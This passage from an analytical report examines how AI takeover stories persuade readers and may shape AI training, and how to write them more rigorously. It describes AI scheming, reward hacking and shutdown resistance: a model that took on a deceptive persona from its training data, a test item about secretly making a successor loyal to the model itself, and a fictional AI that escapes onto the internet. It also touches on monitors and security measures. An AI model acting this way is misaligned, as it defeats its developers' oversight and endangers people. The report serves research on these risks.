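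A near date may frighten people less than writers expect. In March 2024, researchers told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the group given 2026 wasn't significantly more alarmed than the group given 2060. The subject of the message may matter more than the date. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, while campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public action. Several of these researchers work for advocacy groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in which messages work.

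### Experiments with longer texts

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans with no background in computing read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, participants thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the average view of AI's effect on society had changed than if it hadn't. The same ratio for safety testing was 37, but the questions before and after the reading were different, which might explain some of the change. The results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed participants' fear of losing control to AI, the belief closest to a takeover story.

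A talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the Sable story, had a clearer effect on estimates of disaster. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at his talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments for about 48 more. The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

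Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer. Those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a persuasive speaker may give the answer they think he wants. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

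In the newest experiment, *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives under different government policies on science funding and on protecting satellites from hackers. Compared with reading a short standard description, writing the story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It also changed people's views on satellite policy by 0.54 standard deviations. Their views on science funding changed by only 0.16, and the difference from a group that wrote about something unrelated wasn't significant. A story can therefore make a future feel closer to people without changing what they want the government to do.

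Dystopian stories may also affect which actions people find acceptable. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, without reducing their trust in politics. The experiments weren't about AI, but takeover stories often feature a company that is about to destroy everyone, and some readers could conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it.

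### Does more worry mean better judgment?

These experiments measured whether people became more worried or felt closer to a risk, but not whether their beliefs became more accurate. For AI takeover, nobody can tell whether a change from 50% to 57% is an improvement, because nobody knows the true figure. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. But people also become more confident when a good speaker misleads them.

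The newcomers' larger shift is similarly ambiguous, because they had the most to learn from Soares but also knew the fewest objections to his claims. A feeling of understanding doesn't settle the matter either. In an experiment by Appel and colleagues, people who watched a film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea of such robots than people who watched a different film. But that robot was fictional, so their clearer idea could be wrong about real ones.

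Researchers could test whether a story improves readers' forecasts of the near-term events it covers. They could give *AI 2027* to one group, a plain list of its claims to another and an unrelated text to a third, then ask everyone to forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and new laws over the next year. If the first group forecast best, the story would have taught its readers something, but if that group was only the most frightened, the story would have persuaded them without making them better informed.

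### The memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028, after an economic collapse. In the memo, AI agents replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. The unemployed spend less and fall behind on their mortgages. Software firms owned by private investors default on their loans because their customers can now build their own programs. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls 38%.

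No AI rebels or hides in this story, which is closer to an open handover of control. The writers introduced it as a scenario, not a prediction, but investors may still have reacted to it.

The next day, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 800 points, or less than 2%. Shares in some companies that the memo mentioned, including DoorDash and American Express, fell much more. Those falls are better evidence of the memo's influence than the fall in the index, which had other possible causes. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, and he had responded with new ones. The European Union had stopped considering its trade deal with the United States, and investors feared an American attack on Iran. IBM's shares fell about 13% the same day, after Anthropic described how its AI could modernise old business software. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials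 Attacked the Stock Market*, writes only that the memo "may have played a role".

If the story did cause prices to fall, that is strange, because it contained opinions and no new facts. It may have drawn investors' attention to risks they had overlooked. But investors who thought the story was nonsense could also have sold because they expected other people to take it seriously, so a fall in prices is weak evidence that anyone found it convincing.

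Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes its case in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and daily use of AI at work was roughly stable. Replacing office workers on the memo's scale would also take far more computing than companies were using. If all companies tried it, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some of the work. Citadel also argued that AI would lower prices, leaving customers with more to spend, and that owners would spend or reinvest their profits.

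The job figures are evidence against a collapse having already begun in early 2026, but they are weak evidence about 2028. The point about spending is stronger, and Krugman makes it too. He allows one exception: the people and firms that lose from AI could have so much debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but the memo describes something close to it, with unpaid mortgages and failed loans. The disagreement therefore depends partly on debt, and looking up how much the most exposed workers and firms have is much easier for economists than judging the whole story.

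### Was there a panic in 1938?

Krugman compares the memo to Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which told of a Martian invasion through news bulletins. In his account, thousands of Americans panicked, packing churches and fleeing their homes.

Historians now doubt that the panic was nearly that large. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow note that a ratings company telephoned about 5,000 households on the night of the broadcast and found only 2% listening to the play. They argue that newspapers had a motive to exaggerate the panic because they were losing advertising to radio. An estimate that more than a million people were frightened relied on a survey taken weeks later, after people had read about the panic. A. Brad Schwartz studied about 2,000 letters from listeners and found that some people had been terrified, but he found little sign of mass flight.

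The comparison with the memo may be more apt than Krugman intended. "Martians cause panic" and "blog post crashes market" both make good headlines, and in both cases people may have overestimated the story's effect.

### Officials and the race with China

US Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused, China might not.

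The leaders in *AI 2027* face the same problem, but Vance didn't need the scenario to think of it. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The interview shows that the scenario reached the White House, but not that it changed a policy.

Some people who worry about AI fear that stories about an AI race could help start one if they reach officials. A writer may describe the race as a warning, but an official may remember the rival better than the warning and conclude that the country has to go faster. The rival's officials may then see this and speed up too. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a list on an online forum, suggests Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* as a possible case. The essay is a more natural candidate than *AI 2027* because it openly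 argued that the United States should stay ahead.

A simple model shows when this could happen. Suppose two governments each get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 3q points from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, from racing. Holding back is better if q is above 50%. If a story lowers q from 60% to 40%, racing becomes the better choice. If the story has this effect on both governments, both will race, even though each would do better if neither did.

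But the result depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 4 points instead of 2, racing would always be better, whatever anyone had read. People who think money and military advantage drive the race believe the world is more like this second case, so they have little reason to blame the storytellers.

The forum list also links to a 2023 post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up the development of general AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The post is direct testimony that warnings about powerful AI persuaded some people to build it, although Altman is not a neutral witness and Yudkowsky had written much more than stories.

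The *AI 2027* team say they don't intend the scenario as a self-fulfilling prophecy. There is no reason to doubt them, but the scenario's effect depends on what readers do with it. The slower of its two endings at least gives readers who want to avoid disaster a goal other than winning the race.

One small experiment suggests that a frightening story could encourage cooperation instead. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a researcher recruited 42 people from a chat group for readers of the forum LessWrong. About half first imagined being the US president, learning that China was about to hand its military to a rapidly improving AI, and having to decide whether to order an immediate strike. They then gave higher probabilities than the others to four kinds of US-China cooperation over the next 100 years. For example, their average estimate that both countries would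 pause AI development was 19%, compared with 13% in the other group.

In the model above, expecting more cooperation makes holding back more attractive. But 38% of the people who read the crisis story, about eight of them, also ordered the strike. With so few participants, all from one online community, the experiment can't predict how a government would react, but it suggests that one story can push readers both toward holding back and toward striking.

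### Do AI systems learn from stories about AI?

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to continue text, using an enormous amount of writing from the internet. In later stages, called post-training, developers train it to answer questions helpfully and safely. When they tell it that it is an AI assistant, it has to predict what an AI assistant would do next, and its pretraining text contains many AIs that lie, resist being switched off and kill people.

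In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that predictions of misaligned AI could help to produce it (TurnTrout, 2025, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*). Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which a model came to behave as its training data described. Researchers trained the model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they then told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

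Anthropic reported something similar in a commercial model, Claude 4. During training, the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research. Anthropic thought this was probably because the model had been trained on transcripts of those experiments, and it took extra steps to remove the behaviour. The transcripts were research documents, not fiction, but a model that learns to continue text may treat the two in much the same way.

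Turner told Transformer that the effect on real systems was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that the faults researchers find in AI systems look suspiciously like the ones people had predicted online. Either the predictions were right, or researchers find what they look for, or the predictions helped cause the faults.

This makes takeover stories harder to judge as forecasts. If a model hides its aims because it was trained on stories about AIs that do so, those stories will look like successful forecasts even if they were wrong about why AIs hide their aims.

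### Training models with and without stories of bad AI

In the most thorough test so far, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one case and well in the other. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

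The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Another AI system wrote the questions from well-known texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, based on Agent-4's plans for its successor, the model chooses between making its successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model itself. The artificial documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles, but not those in the questions based on textbooks. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

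| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to situations they didn't cover. The harm from documents about bad behaviour is much less certain. They raised the rate by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. Choosing at random would score 50%, so a result of 51% could mean that the model barely distinguished between the two actions.

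The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed research, news and everyday discussion as well as fiction, so the experiment can't show that novels and films cause that harm.

After post-training, when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one whose training included the good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. But the extra documents could do lasting harm if the researchers added them near the end of pretraining.

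All of these results come from multiple-choice questions put to models far weaker than the best ones of 2026. The researchers didn't test whether the models would behave the same way while doing real work, or after the much heavier post-training that large companies use.

### Should writers keep quiet?

Some readers have told the *AI 2027* team not to publish such stories, because the stories might cause the misalignment they warn about. The team replies in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It discusses Anthropic research in which models trained on documents about reward hacking began to do it themselves. Even simple post-training removed most of this behaviour, if it addressed what the models did and not just the format of their answers. AI Futures Project thinks the effect usually occurs only when the training material is very prominent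 and there is little later correction.

The results from Tice and colleagues only partly agree, because a large difference between their models remained after post-training. But their safety training mostly taught models to refuse dangerous or offensive requests, rather than to avoid deception or seeking power. Post-training may work well against the faults it targets and leave others in place. That would be reassuring about reward hacking, which developers can see and measure, but less so about a model that hides its aims.

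The team also argues that one more story adds very little to the training data. The amount of text Tice and colleagues used supports this. They added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of artificial documents during the main part of pretraining. A 40,000-word story has roughly 50,000 tokens, so matching that amount would take about 100,000 such stories. A famous scenario leads to thousands of articles, summaries and discussions, which models are also trained on, but even all of those would probably fall far short of 5 billion tokens.

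AI companies can do more about the problem than writers can. They could filter stories of hostile AI out of the training text or label them as bad examples. They could also add stories about AI systems that behave well, which current evidence suggests works better than filtering. Many of the documents that Tice and colleagues added describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model trained without such examples may be less prepared to make that choice.

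Filtering might still be useful for technical details. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that models shouldn't read about the security measures developers use on them. A model that has to work out for itself how to get round those measures is more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article thinks an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, whatever it had read. In his view, fictional AIs resist for the same reason, and stories are not the main cause of the behaviour in real ones. If he is right, better stories can't remove the danger, though they might still affect how today's models behave. Researchers could test this by training some models with such stories and others without, then giving both groups long tasks in which avoiding shutdown would help them succeed.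 If the models trained without the stories resisted shutdown just as often, the stories wouldn't be the cause.

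## How can a takeover story be written and read so that it informs?

A takeover story follows one route from start to finish and shows people and AI systems reacting to one another. Risk analysts, philosophers, game designers and company planners use tools that give up some of this to show things a plot can't. Applying these tools to the Omega tale helps show their strengths and gaps.

### Mapping many routes at once

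Engineers in the nuclear industry use fault trees to work out how a system could fail. They put the failure at the top and work backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, while an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that analysts can use the tree to find critical combinations of causes and, if they have the data, estimate the probability of the failure.

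*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a global disaster caused by a superintelligence that seizes control. The disaster happens only if superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the first self-improving system, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting. Preventing any one of these six conditions would prevent this kind of disaster.

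Lower down, the tree branches into alternatives. The first system could be a copy of a human brain, for example, or a program that is below human level at most things but has a talent for AI research. Prometheus is the second kind, so a reader who knows only Tegmark's tale has seen one branch. The tree also has boxes marked "other" for routes that nobody has thought of. In places, Barrett and Baum didn't know whether AI developers would need several safety measures or only one, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?", where a novelist would have had to choose.

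A fault tree is bad at showing time and strategy. It doesn't show people noticing a threat and changing their plans, or an AI that behaves well only while it is watched. This tree would also miss the Omega Team's takeover. Prometheus stays in its room and obeys, so containment never fails, and an analyst would record no disaster even though a handful of people had taken over the world. The analyst could put a different event at the top of the tree but would first have to think of it, which a story can help with.

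Fault trees have a fairly good record in nuclear power. In 1975 an American study of reactor safety found that small leaks and operators' mistakes deserved more attention, and four years later both contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. But the engineers had failure rates for pumps and valves, while Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because the figures were too uncertain, so nobody can score their tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as which safety measure to fund first.

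### Putting a number on each step

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks a takeover into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
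| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. A reader who disagrees can say which one they would change and by how much. Someone who puts the third step at 80% instead of 40%, for example, gets about 10%. Researchers can also check the steps separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table matching the claims it examines to Carlsmith's.

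The total is imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%. He describes the total as a lower bound, because AI systems could take over without all six steps happening. He deliberately excludes cases where people use AI to seize power, so his estimate doesn't cover the Omega Team's takeover either.

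Carlsmith took two precautions that story writers could copy. He restated the argument with fewer steps, in case a long list was lowering his overall probability estimate, and in terms of things going well, in case the wording was affecting his answers. No one can yet say whether these precautions, or the method itself, made his estimate more accurate.

### Letting other people play the opponents

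In a tabletop exercise, different people make the decisions that Tegmark made for every government, rival and voter in his story. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Intelligence Rising, in which two teams play countries and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses how to spend its research effort and takes up to two policy actions, without knowing what the others are choosing. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices at once. Like a real government, a team playing a country can't respond to everything at once, because it can take only two policy actions per turn.

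The game's three senior facilitators looked back on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. They found that races between the teams were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements which then came under strain, and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. But the designers built the game around a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the instability may reflect the design. The facilitator also has to decide which actions succeed, much as a novelist does. No player can show what a superintelligence would do with its greater intelligence.

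The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped develop the game and surveys players before and after they play. On its *Intelligence Rising* page, the centre promises publications based on these surveys. Surveys alone can't show whether the players' views became more accurate. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports a more practical result, a list of things governments should prepare before a crisis, including channels for coordinating their response. Such a list can be useful even if the crisis in the exercise never happens.

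The best evidence that role-playing improves forecasts comes from disputes between people. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested it on six real conflicts, including pay disputes. Participants who acted out the conflicts predicted the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 28% for participants who only read about them and 37% for experts in game theory. These results are a good reason to role-play how Congress or a rival company would respond to Prometheus, but a much weaker reason to trust a person playing Prometheus.

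### Planning for several futures

Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit scenario planning with helping the oil company Shell do much better than its competitors in the 1973 oil crisis. Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack, had given managers several contrasting accounts of the oil market, including one in which the producing countries forced prices up sharply. Managers could then look for decisions that would make sense under more than one account.

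A plan can be tested against several scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Protecting an AI model from theft, for example, would help against a foreign government, a criminal gang or a faction inside the company. A reader of one story can test a plan against only one future. But even a handful of scenarios can leave out what actually happens, and managers may have to choose between plans that each suit a different scenario. They can't do that sensibly without some idea of the odds.

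Shell's success is weak evidence that writing scenarios helps, since companies that wrote them and were surprised anyway rarely become case studies. Experiments on forecasters have had mixed results. Tetlock found that experts became less accurate after working through scenarios, while Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters did better after training that included making sure their probabilities didn't add up to more than 100%.

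### What happens next?

AI Futures Project says its team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the events up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and did it all again. After they finished the ending in which AI takes over, they took several attempts to write a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

They also used about 25 tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that when they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they would stop writing, run some war games and take ideas from what the players did. They considered using the events of one game as the plot but decided to write their own. More than 100 people commented on the draft from December 2024.

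Starting again is a good habit because writers are reluctant to change an early event once later chapters depend on it. The team also had to revise an early draft in which California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law, because the real bill didn't.

Asking what happens next can also lead a writer to an unlikely ending, even if the writer picks the likeliest event at each point. Suppose an AI race has a 55% chance of continuing and a 45% chance of slowing down. If it continues, the chances are 40% for an AI takeover, 30% for a treaty and 30% for a standoff. If it slows down, the countries always sign a treaty. The writer will choose a race that continues and ends in takeover, which has a 22% chance. But a treaty has a 61.5% chance, almost three times as high, because it can follow either a slowdown (45%) or a race that continues (16.5%).

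A second ending helps with this, but *AI 2027*'s two endings share the same first two and a half years, so they can't show what would follow if those years went differently. The story also has J. D. Vance winning the 2028 election. Kokotajlo says the team had very little confidence in this and just needed to choose someone. A note saying so beside the sentence would be useful to readers.

### Linking each step to research

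Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022. In the story, a researcher at a company called MoogleBook runs a routine automated search for better AI models. One of these models, HQU, reads a text about Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns on people to make paperclips. HQU considers that it might be Clippy and works out that, if it is, it could earn an enormous reward by acting as Clippy would. It then escapes onto the internet, copies itself and takes over.

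Branwen links many of the story's steps to research, such as papers on how models improve as they get bigger and how they can learn new tasks from a few examples. These links make it much easier for a reader who doubts a step to check what researchers have found. Adding links also helps the writer notice stipulations, since a step with nothing to link to is probably one.

The links support the individual steps better than they support the whole chain. A paper showing that a model exploited a bug in a video game to raise its score supports the idea that models can pursue reward in unwanted ways. It doesn't show that a model would read about Clippy and conclude that it should take over the world, or that one training run would produce all the necessary abilities. A writer could improve on Branwen's method by noting beside each link whether researchers have seen the step itself or only a milder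 version, and by adding the best evidence against that step.

### Letting other writers criticise the draft

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, had writers produce short stories about how AI might develop and critique the realism of each other's work. Kokotajlo worked there, and his 2021 scenario seems to have started at an online workshop run by the project, where everyone wrote against a timer. He then worked on it half-time for about two months to produce the published version.

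Some people at the workshop wrote timelines with dates, as he did, while others described a day in the life of a character in 2035. Both can be useful, but a timeline gives critics much more to dispute than a scene such as a conversation over breakfast. They can argue, for example, that a factory would take four years to build instead of one.

Critics notice things that writers miss, because writers already know how their plot is supposed to work. A critic might have asked Tegmark why Disney doesn't try to hire the animators at the company in his story. The most useful critics disagree with the writer about AI. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI are nearly all worried about it, and a group of such people would probably miss the same things he does.

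### Could trusted news channels win elections everywhere?

A reader can turn a plot point, such as the tale's political takeover, into something to check. In Nautilus, the Omegas' news channels begin persuading people about two years after Prometheus launches, and landslide election wins follow. Tegmark doesn't say how large the landslides are or when they happen.

If a real team launched its system at the end of 2026, and we allow two years after the persuasion begins for elections to be held, the claim could be, "By the end of 2030, AI-run news channels with one owner will have added at least ten points to the winner's margin in national elections in at least three countries." In an evenly divided two-party country, adding ten points would require 5% of voters to switch sides, because each switch changes the margin by two votes.

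Someone would also have to show that the channels caused the change. Economists have done this for ordinary television by comparing places that could receive a channel with similar places that couldn't. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found in 2007 that Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 points in the towns where cable companies carried it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found a much larger effect in Russia's 1999 election, where access to NTV, the only national channel independent of the government, cut the government party's vote by about nine points. So one channel can shift many votes if viewers have few alternatives, but the Omegas also have to win in countries where viewers have many.

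Prometheus might be far more persuasive than either channel. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in nearly 19,000 online conversations. In the experiments on political views, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI moved them by about 13 points more, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions and prepared for about eight hours moved them by about 8 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

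The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. These results fit the tale's personalised courses better than its news channels, because a broadcaster can't answer each viewer's objections.

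The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, about ten months later for most of them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

As a rough calculation, suppose the channels reach 30% of voters and each point on the scale means 1% of those voters change their vote. This probably overstates how many switch, because people can change their mind about a policy and still vote for the same party. If the effect on election day is 1.9 points, about 0.6% of all voters switch, which changes the margin by 1.1 points. If repeated viewing keeps the effect at 12.9 points, about 3.9% switch and the margin changes by 7.7 points, still short of the ten points claimed. A change of 1.1 points could decide a close election, but a landslide would need a larger audience, a stronger effect, or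 both.

The experiments can't show that an AI's owner would control elections. Participants were volunteers paid to have the conversation, whereas most voters can ignore a political channel. The researchers didn't measure votes, and each participant heard from one persuader, without the opponents that an election campaign has. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning and estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Rival parties could also use AI, and the two sides' efforts might largely cancel out. Even a party that won with the Omegas' help could later ignore them, and courts, armies and civil servants could still resist that party.

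The claim would fail if rivals got equally persuasive AI, if journalists exposed the owner and destroyed viewers' trust, or if the effect kept fading even among regular viewers. Researchers could test for fading by giving randomly chosen people several months of access to an AI-run news service and then asking how they voted. If regular viewers' votes changed by no more than the 1.9 points that remained after one conversation, the claim would be in serious doubt.

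If the claim were coming true, an early sign would be that AI-run news channels with a single owner reached about a third of adults every week in several countries. Surveys of news use would show this well before any landslide, if someone had traced who owned the channels. The 2030 claim looks very unlikely on present evidence, though it looks quite possible that an AI-run campaign could tip a close election.

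A writer could make the plot more believable by replacing the news channels with a popular chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so the owner wouldn't need to build an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. Testers could watch for this by asking the same political questions every month and checking whether the answers drift towards what the owner wants.

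### Checklists

For a writer:

- Mark every stipulation, including the ones you chose because the plot needed something there.
- Give probabilities wherever the story could branch, and include "something else" among the options.
- Ask someone who disagrees with you to play the people who would want to stop the takeover, and keep their best move in the story.
- Write a rival story with a different ending, and change at least one early premise as well as the final choice.

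For a reader:

- Find the crux by asking which single premise, if it turned out to be false, would do most to change your mind.
- Remove one detail at a time and see whether the ending still follows. If it doesn't, look for evidence for that detail outside the story.
- Ask what the story rules out, and write down a date by which you would expect to have seen it.
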